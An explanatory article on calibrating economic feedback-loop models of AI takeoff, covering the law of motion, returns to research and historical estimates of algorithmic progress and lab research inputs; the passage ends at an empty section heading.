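# Calibrating feedback-loop models of AI takeoff with historical data

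## What feedback-loop takeoff models are and which parameters they need

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a large part of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Nobody knows how long it would last. Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate its length with mathematical models of a feedback loop in which AI systems do research on AI, the research yields better AI systems, and those systems do more and better research.

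Loops of this kind are common. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design tools, which help design better chips, but this loop has not produced runaway progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may differ because each generation of systems could do so much of the work of building the next. They focus on software because improvements can be used in research almost immediately, while better chips require manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion would be a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from software improvements alone, without additional compute (computing power) or people.

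The output of the loop is the software level, A, which is how much AI performance a unit of compute yields with given algorithms, data and training methods. If a new training method reaches the same test score with half the compute, A has doubled. Algorithmic progress is the growth of A, which researchers usually state as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

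The input is research effort, R, which combines human researchers, AI systems doing research and the compute that both spend on experiments.

### The law of motion

Most of the models connect R to A with one equation:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The model's behavior depends mainly on the two exponents.

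λ, the parallelization exponent, is the percentage rise in the speed of improvement when research effort rises by one percent. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. At λ = 0.5 it gives only 41 percent more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the usual reason for a value below one as a "stepping-on-toes effect": researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

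β, the idea-difficulty exponent, measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as the software level rises. Ord's name for this is the "fishing-out effect". It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

At β = 1, every doubling of the software level halves its growth rate unless research effort rises to compensate. At β = 0.5 the growth rate drops by 29 percent per doubling. At β = 0 past progress has no effect on the growth rate, and if β were negative, old discoveries would make new ones so much easier that growth would accelerate with no increase in effort at all. (Some authors write φ for 1 − β.)

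Separate values for λ and β are hard to come by, but their ratio is easier. Suppose software and research effort each grow at a constant rate, a situation economists call balanced growth. Write g_A and g_R for the two rates. For g_A to stay constant, the push from rising effort has to cancel the drag from harder ideas exactly, so λ · g_R = β · g_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

This ratio is the returns to research. On such a path cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so r is also the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Anyone who knows how fast software improved, and how fast the effort behind it grew, can compute r with a single division. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β, so his values and those of other authors do not line up.)

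### Closing the loop

So far R comes from outside the equation. Now let AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of compute. If A measures how efficiently AI systems run, then doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with c·A, where c reflects the compute available, gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

A is the only variable on the right side, so the outcome depends on the sign of λ − β, or equivalently on whether r is above or below one.

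- If r < 1, the growth rate falls as software improves. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If r > 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the mathematics A reaches infinity at a finite date.

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field takes the infinity literally. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below one, because software will reach computational and physical limits. The practical question is how much software could improve before then.

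Chan and colleagues average central estimates for three subfields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They calculate that, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after roughly a year and a half. If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, each doubling would take 23 percent longer than the last.

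The ratio of the exponents determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so depends on their difference. Halving both of Chan and colleagues' exponents leaves r at about 1.4, but the growth rate then rises by 14 percent per doubling instead of 31. Their λ of 1.40 also looks odd, because it means that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. This is a reason to trust the ratio more than either exponent, and to be wary of any forecast of pace that needs both.

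The substitution of c·A for R follows directly when A measures the efficiency of running AI systems. When A measures training efficiency, a higher A yields more capable systems rather than more of them, so the substitution works only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those capability gains. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable and note that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. Ord similarly objects that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He thinks such a model may still serve as a lower bound, since AI systems could also spend their effort on becoming smarter.

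The threshold r = 1 applies only when AI does all the research, so that a one percent rise in the software level raises research effort by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general test, which amounts to multiplying r by the percentage rise in research effort from a one percent rise in the software level. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds one. If AI does a modest share of the work, so that one percent better software adds only 0.3 percent to research effort, r must exceed 3.3.

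### When one input holds back the others

Research effort lumps together things that are not alike. A thousand extra researchers with no chips to run experiments on may achieve very little, and the models need a parameter for how little. This is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which expresses how easily one input replaces another. It enters through the constant-elasticity formula, here with E for experimental compute, L for research labor (human or AI) and α for the weight on compute:

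R = [α · E^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and one unit of each input, R = 1. We then hold compute fixed and multiply the labor.

| σ | ρ | R with 10 times the labor | R with 100 times the labor | R with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

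(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of E times L.)

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in researchers less than doubles research effort, and no further increase would double it. This is what economists mean by the scarcer input limiting output. Every σ below one implies a ceiling on research effort, but at σ = 0.9 the ceiling is 512 times the starting level, so a takeoff could go a long way before reaching it. A takeoff model therefore needs an estimate of how far σ is below one.

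With experimental compute fixed and σ below one, research effort eventually stops rising with A. The growth rate then falls as ideas get harder to find, even if r is well above one. At σ = 1 with equal weights, effort keeps rising, but only with the square root of A, so the loop needs r above 2 to accelerate. Software progress can ease these limits if it reduces the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips support more experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that it may not reduce that compute by much, in which case the simple loop overstates the case for explosive growth.

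### Where the equations come from

The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in words in 1965, and by 1985 Ray Solomonoff had written differential equations in which AI labor makes computer hardware improve faster. The law of motion above comes instead from the study of why economies grow.

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicted this. In the notation used here, the older models set β to zero, and Jones let it be positive. In his version, growth still comes from research, but a larger research workforce does not permanently raise the growth rate. Sustained growth requires the workforce to keep growing, which in the long run depends on population growth. Fully automated research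 removes this limit, since the number of AI researchers grows with A instead of with the population.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how hard it is to find new ideas across industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, their figure for r, as Epoch AI reports it, is about 0.32, which means that research effort has to double about three times for productivity to double once. An economy with returns that low would not accelerate if it automated its research with fixed resources. The argument for takeoff therefore depends on AI software having higher returns than the economy as a whole.

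Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, brought in machines. They treated research as a set of tasks, let capital take over some of them, and combined the tasks with an elasticity below one. If machines take over a fixed share of the tasks and then stop, the level of output rises but its long-run growth rate does not (so long as ideas keep getting harder to find), because the humans doing the remaining tasks become the scarce input. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, long-run growth does rise, since the same researchers crowd onto fewer and fewer tasks. And if machines take over everything, their equations yield infinite income in finite time. With an elasticity of exactly one, partial automation can be enough for that. (In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks one step of the proof of this last result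 as wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one.)

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, Tom Davidson combined Jones's treatment of research with task-based automation and made compute the quantity that determines what AI can do. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical summary of his model, also lists Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast of when advanced AI will arrive among the model's predecessors. Davidson defined takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. This period starts and ends earlier than takeoff in the sense used here.

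### Calibration, estimation and the past

The same equation can produce a fizzle, steady growth or an explosion, depending on the values of λ, β and σ. The theory does not supply these values, so they have to come from another source.

One way to get them is statistical estimation, which means collecting data on both research effort and software, fitting the equation to the data, and reporting the best-fitting value with its uncertainty. Epoch AI did this for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. It used the number of tests to measure research effort. To measure the software level, it converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computation that would have produced the same gain. It estimated r at about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of one is only slightly more than one standard error away.

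Calibration is looser. The modeler sets each parameter from data, other people's studies or judgment, then works out what the model implies. Cunningham and colleagues offer what they call a very rough calibration, in which the software level triples every year and research effort, judging by the growth of staff and chips, also triples. That makes r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is on the threshold for full automation. Such a figure has no standard error, and small changes in the inputs move it a lot. For example, r would be 1.6 if research effort had doubled each year and 0.8 if it had quadrupled.

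Both methods rely on historical data, almost all of it from years in which humans did the research, because nobody has yet observed the closed loop running. Chan and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic, a leading AI company, that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. That is a fast rise, but it is still far from research without people, which is what the condition r > 1 concerns.

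To apply that evidence to automated research, Cunningham and colleagues assume that people, AI researchers and experimental compute all feed into a single quantity R, and that only this total affects the speed of improvement. Under this assumption, the history of human research can serve as evidence about future automated research, but data from the human era cannot confirm the assumption itself. Chan and colleagues also note that economists have validated the growth equations only against growth rates of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion could mean double-digit rates or far higher.

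## Measuring how fast AI software has improved

Calculating r requires two growth rates, one for research effort and one for the software level. Nobody observes the software level directly. When a new AI model beats an old one, its developer has usually used more compute as well as better algorithms and data. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the gain the extra compute would have produced by itself and attribute the rest to software.

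Economists have measured technological progress this way since Robert Solow's work in 1957. If an economy grows by 3 percent in a year, and growth in machinery and labor accounts for 1.8 percent, the remaining 1.2 percent is the Solow residual. Anything the economist mismeasures or leaves out also ends up in the residual. Similarly, an analyst who underestimates how much compute contributed to AI progress will overestimate how much software did.

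### The estimate from 231 language models

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 400 language models from around 200 papers. The method requires each model's publication date, size, amount of training text, and loss, which measures its error in predicting words in one of three standard collections of text. They had all of this data for 231 models.

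They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how the loss falls as models grow:

loss = a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. The other four letters are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then added time. They assumed that better software makes a model perform as if it were larger and had more training text than it really has, by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date:

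loss = a / (N · e^(mt))^p + b / (D · e^(nt))^q

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If two models have the same N and D but the later one has a lower loss, m and n must account for the difference. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so software improvements multiply effective compute by e^((m+n)t), and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (m+n) years. Fitting the formula to the data gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

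A halving time of 8.4 months means 12/8.4 = 1.43 halvings a year. The compute needed for the same performance therefore falls by a factor of 2^1.43 = 2.7 each year, or by 63 percent. The growth rate g_A in the formula for r is the natural logarithm of this factor, about 0.99 a year. The ends of the interval correspond to yearly factors of 6.3 and 1.8.

This interval was calculated assuming that the formula is correct. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and ranked them by how well each predicted models left out of the fitting. Pooling the ten best versions hardly changes the central estimate (7.8 months), but it widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which is equivalent to a yearly factor of between 1.6 and 256.

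Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from software. They caution that no comparison in their dataset shows a gain even half that large. They also point out that developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Their method also cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training data.

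The economist Parker Whitfill raised a more serious problem in 2025. The formula assumes that every lab has software of the same quality on a given date, but some labs have much better algorithms and data than others. If the labs with better software also train larger models, the fit will give a wrong estimate of how much compute contributes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an overview by Anson Ho, acknowledges that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his own paper estimated. Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

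Research on image recognition offers some outside support for the general pace. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which developed the method in that field, found a halving time of nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report. An older study avoided the statistical problem by running the programs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown rebuilt well-known image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Their approach needs no scaling law, but it measures progress only at AlexNet's level of performance, which takes very little compute to reach by current standards.

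### Faster estimates from benchmarks

Since 2023, AI developers have put much more effort into post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, capture the results of post-training better than the loss does.

Benchmarks are awkward for measuring long trends because each covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, and strong models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score is an S-shaped function of the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and used 1,324 scores to solve for all the capabilities and difficulties together.

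Removing the effect of compute requires an estimate of how much capability rises with compute when the software stays the same. This estimate comes from Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes several sizes trained with the same recipe. On average, capability within a generation rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. After subtracting this effect, capability among the leading models still rose by 0.297 a year. Software progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

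The number 0.168 is an average over three generations with four models each. It is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it change the estimate of software progress a lot. The estimate is fourfold a year with the Llama 2 figure of 0.20 and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 figure of 0.12. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range is a factor of 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to a factor of 9.

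The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. The author used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, the author drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgment of each line.

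The lines imply very different rates. One, through six models from a seven-month period in 2025, implies a 30,000-fold fall per year. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that the method overstates catch-up because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data over time, and newer models often spend extra compute on reasoning when they run, which isn't counted as training compute. He still agreed that a factor of 3 is too low for catch-up. After weighing other evidence, the author forecasts a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

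Even an accurate catch-up rate would be a poor guide to takeoff. Labs that are catching up know that the goal is reachable, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. A lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. It has to make new discoveries, and the compute needed to repeat last year's result does not show how fast it can make them.

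Ho's overview also gives his personal best guess for all of training, including post-training, as a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy", and the pre-training estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300. One of his reasons for believing in fast progress is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet does far better on a broad exam-style benchmark. He calculates that this implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which supports rapid progress but not necessarily a factor of 10.

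He also doubts that algorithms could account for that much. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and tenfold progress each year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Ho thinks that much of it may come from better training data, on which developers now spend billions of dollars. If so, what these studies call algorithmic progress comes partly from spending on data, which a count of researchers and chips would not include.

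### The cost of running AI

All of these estimates concern the cost of training a model. The number of AI researchers a lab can run on its chips depends instead on the cost of inference, which means running a model after training. Falling inference prices give some evidence about this cost.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model read and wrote by the lowest market price at the time. Counting the text matters because a reasoning model with a low price per word can still be expensive to use if it writes a lot before answering. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only the models that offered the best value when they appeared. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond,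 a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on problems from a mathematics competition.

Prices also fall because of competition and cheaper hardware. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no seller can charge much above cost. For these models, prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond. Hardware costs fell by 30 percent a year, or by a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a yearly factor of 3.2 for software, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The mathematics problems give almost the same figure, 3.3.

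The estimate of rapid progress depends heavily on which models the analysis includes. Adding open-weight models that did not offer the best value lowers the software factor to 1.9 on the mathematics problems and to 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, which would mean that efficiency there got slightly worse. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues reply that developers build models for many purposes besides doing one benchmark cheaply. This is reasonable, since a lab automating its research would choose the most efficient system for the job.

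The rate of improvement also varies with the difficulty of the work. Before any correction for competition or hardware, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. The cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. A lab can therefore run many more copies of last year's best system on the same chips, even though the newest one may cost more to run than any before it.

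### Retraining old models

Another way to measure software's contribution is to train old and new designs side by side. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models (1.6 million to 29 million parameters). They used the same training text throughout and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The oldest design was the LSTM, a common type of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017. They compared it with a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer, in which they had undone four later improvements.

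The researchers first changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplied together, the separate savings imply that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but a direct comparison found a factor of only 7.9, because the improvements partly overlap. Including rough figures from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network at a time) brings the total to about 76. The standard estimate for the whole period is 22,000, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

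Their explanation is that the biggest improvements save more compute in larger training runs. When they trained each design at a range of sizes, the reducible part of the loss (what remains after subtracting the error that no model can avoid) fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the transformer, where C is training compute. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. Its advantage grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The retro transformer improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one, so the advantage from the later refinements does not grow with compute in this way.

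Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. It has three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes 3.7. This figure comes from a published formula and not from their experiments.
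- Everything that works equally well at any scale contributes 2.6.

The total corresponds to a factor of 2.1 a year over the eleven years, but the scale-independent part comes to only about 9 percent a year. They leave out data and text splitting because they consider the available figures too uncertain. Including them would raise the scale-independent part to at most 26 percent a year.

For a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens with fixed compute, this is a serious difficulty. If most of the measured progress came from using a few good designs in ever larger training runs, that progress would have been much slower without the growth in compute. At 10^16 operations, for example, the gain might be only about 20-fold. The historical growth of A then overstates what researchers, human or artificial, would have achieved with the chips they started with. On the other hand,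 a lab that automates its research today already has an enormous amount of compute. If its AI researchers discovered a design as much better than the transformer as the transformer was than the LSTM, the lab could have the full benefit at once. The past record cannot show how often such discoveries happen, because this one contains only one switch of that size. (Whether to put scale dependence into the equations is a separate choice.)

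Scale dependence also means that the rate of progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of the series grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

The 3,360-fold total requires extrapolating the curves over at least four orders of magnitude, because, according to Epoch AI, none of the experiments used more than about 10^18 operations. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at the small end, gives totals from 485 to 35,860, and the upper figure exceeds the standard estimate of 22,000. Better-tuned LSTMs might also scale better than these did, and the experiments did not cover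 post-training or new sources of data. Ho adds that AI capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

The experiments show that the main residual estimates rest on a doubtful assumption. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues and Ho, Denain and colleagues both assume that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a training run of any size, but the proportion saved by the transformer, the largest single improvement on record, varied with the size of the run. The experiments do not establish that software progress independent of scale has been as slow as 9 percent a year.

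### Choosing the right estimate for a feedback loop

A model that turns better software directly into more AI researchers requires an estimate of how fast inference efficiency grows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains why by separating two effects of progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the research tasks that AI can already perform, much as population growth adds workers. Capability gains let AI take on tasks it could not do before. The fall in the compute needed to run a fixed set of tasks measures the first effect. This figure should include gains from distillation, since a lab can distill its own best model and run more copies of the result.

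Training efficiency suits a model like Cunningham and colleagues', which does not assume that research effort rises in proportion to A. The central estimates for text prediction and inference happen to be close, at 2.7 and about 3, but both have wide intervals.

Choosing a factor of 10 a year instead of 3 raises g_A from 1.1 to 2.3, which doubles r for the same growth in research effort. AI companies hold most of the data that would settle the matter, and Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of efficiency within labs among the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve. The table gives each study's estimate of the factor by which the required compute falls each year.

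| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year | Use in a feedback-loop model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training efficiency, image recognition at the 2012 level | 1.7 | Historical comparison |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training efficiency, image recognition | 2.5 | Historical comparison |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Training efficiency, text prediction | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | Models that define A by training compute; omits post-training |
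| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training efficiency, from retraining old designs | 2.1 at the growing compute of the largest runs; about 1.1 for the scale-independent part | Test of how much progress fixed compute would allow |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training efficiency, benchmark scores | 6 (1 to 50) | Models that define A by training compute |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Training efficiency, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | Models that define A by training compute; a judgment |
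| MIRI | Catch-up cost in training compute | 16 to 60; author's forecast 20 (2 to 200) | Spread of existing capabilities, not progress at the frontier |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Inference efficiency, fixed benchmark scores | About 3 (1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond) | Models in which A sets the number of AI researchers |

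## Measuring how fast research inputs have grown

The other growth rate needed for r is g_R, the growth of research effort. Nobody observes research effort directly either, so modelers estimate it from the number of research papers or authors, the number of employees at AI laboratories, the laboratories' spending, or the compute they use for experiments. These measures grow at different rates, so the choice among them changes the estimate of r.

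### Papers and people

Papers and their authors are easy to count because public databases sort papers by field and year and cover both universities and companies. But a count gives a minor variation on a known method the same weight as the transformer, and it omits compute and anything companies keep secret. It is also hard to decide which fields to include. Language models rely on residual connections, a way of passing information around layers of a network, which came from research on image recognition. Counting only language papers would miss that work, but adding every image recognition paper would include many that never helped language models.

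Laboratory headcount more directly measures the work that produces leading models. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A forum post, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, puts the yearly growth factor at 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for Google DeepMind, with the younger companies growing faster. The technology news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023.

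Many of these employees do no research. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's open positions in about a year, and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Job postings reflect hiring plans rather than current staff, but they suggest that researchers are a shrinking share of employees. If total staff triples while the research share falls from 50 to 40 percent, the number of researchers grows only 2.4-fold.

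*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) had to assume that the share of staff who are researchers stays constant, because its headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Companies are also hard to compare, because Epoch AI's count for Google covers only the main AI division, which may exclude the kind of support staff that OpenAI's total includes.

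### Compute for experiments

The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These spending figures include the cost of serving customers, which is not research.

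Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute budget in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost the company was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that this cost was spread over two years, so OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Together with training, that makes $5 billion for research and development.

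It then estimated the cost of the released models' final training runs. For GPT-4.5, for example, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, or 10 percent of the $5 billion. The other 90 percent paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they rely on projections for the last months of the year.

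Two Chinese developers had a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the companies' stock-listing documents to estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

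A split for one year does not show how fast experimental compute grew, so Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report of that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. They call it the coarsest of their variables. Fixing the ratio assumes that experimental compute grew exactly as fast as the compute in final training runs. If the ratio really was constant, its value does not affect the growth rate. If laboratories have shifted compute toward experiments over time, the method underestimates the growth of experimental compute.

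OpenAI's total research compute, including the final runs, is a more direct measure. Epoch AI reports that spending on it rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.8. The amount of computation grew faster than spending because a dollar bought more of it each year.

### Weighting the inputs by cost

Neither staff nor compute alone measures research effort. Cunningham and colleagues combine them by weighting each input's growth by its share of research spending:

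g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

S is a share of spending, and g is a growth rate (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). L is human researchers, E is experimental compute, and K is the compute that runs AI systems doing research.

The formula depends on the assumption that laboratories minimize cost, meaning that they buy the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research effort. Suppose an extra dollar of compute added more to research than an extra dollar of salaries. The laboratory could then get more research for the same money by hiring fewer people and renting more chips, and it would keep shifting money until the last dollar spent on each input added the same amount. At that point, if compute accounts for 70 percent of the budget, one percent more compute costs 0.7 percent of the budget and raises research effort by 0.7 percent. (This also assumes that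 doubling every input doubles R. Cunningham and colleagues can assume this freely, because any loss from researchers getting in each other's way goes into λ.)

Laboratories may not be able to adjust their mix of compute and labor smoothly. They sign contracts for chips well in advance, and sometimes they cannot get as many as they want at the going price. In that case, an extra dollar of compute is worth more to them than an extra dollar of salaries, and compute's share of costs understates how much it matters. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending still reveals what a company believes each input contributes, though the company may be wrong. The shares can also change as inputs grow, depending on how easily compute and labor can replace each other.

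The same calculation can start from total spending. Spending grows when a laboratory buys more inputs or pays more for each, so g_R equals the growth rate of spending minus the growth rate of input prices. The right price index is hard to find because compute prices fall quickly and wages do not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing index that fits AI research.

Seventy percent is a reasonable middle value for compute's share of spending on research compute and staff. Epoch AI gives figures for parts of 2025 at the two listed Chinese companies. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million, so compute's share was 75 percent at MiniMax and 72 percent at Z.ai. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on everything except compute. Because the second figure covers more than research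 staff, compute's share was at least 59 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

### One laboratory measured three ways

At Anthropic, for example, staff grows 2.4-fold a year and compute spending grows fourfold. We assume that research takes a constant share of the company's compute and staff. If compute gets 30 percent cheaper each year, the rate of decline in hardware costs that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used for inference, then the quantity of compute grows by a factor of 4/0.7, or 5.7, a year. The last column shows the r that follows if software improves threefold a year.

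| Measure of research effort | Factor per year | g_R | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount alone | 2.4 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Compute alone | 5.7 | 1.74 | 0.63 |
| 70 percent compute, 30 percent staff | 4.4 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

Measuring research inputs by employee count implies that fully automated research accelerates, while measuring them by chip count implies that it slows down. The exact weights matter less than whether compute is included. The weighted factor is 4.0 with a compute share of 60 percent and 4.8 with a share of 80 percent, so r stays between 0.7 and 0.8. Failing to correct for cheaper compute would raise r to 0.89. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, the weights make no difference because staff and compute grow at the same rate.

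The result also depends on the company. For OpenAI, with staff doubling each year and research compute spending up by a factor of 1.8, the same steps give a weighted factor of 2.4 and an r of about 1.3. The returns to research are unlikely to differ this much between two companies that do such similar work. The difference more likely arises because the calculation attributes the whole industry's software progress to each company but counts only that company's own inputs.

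### Errors in the input series

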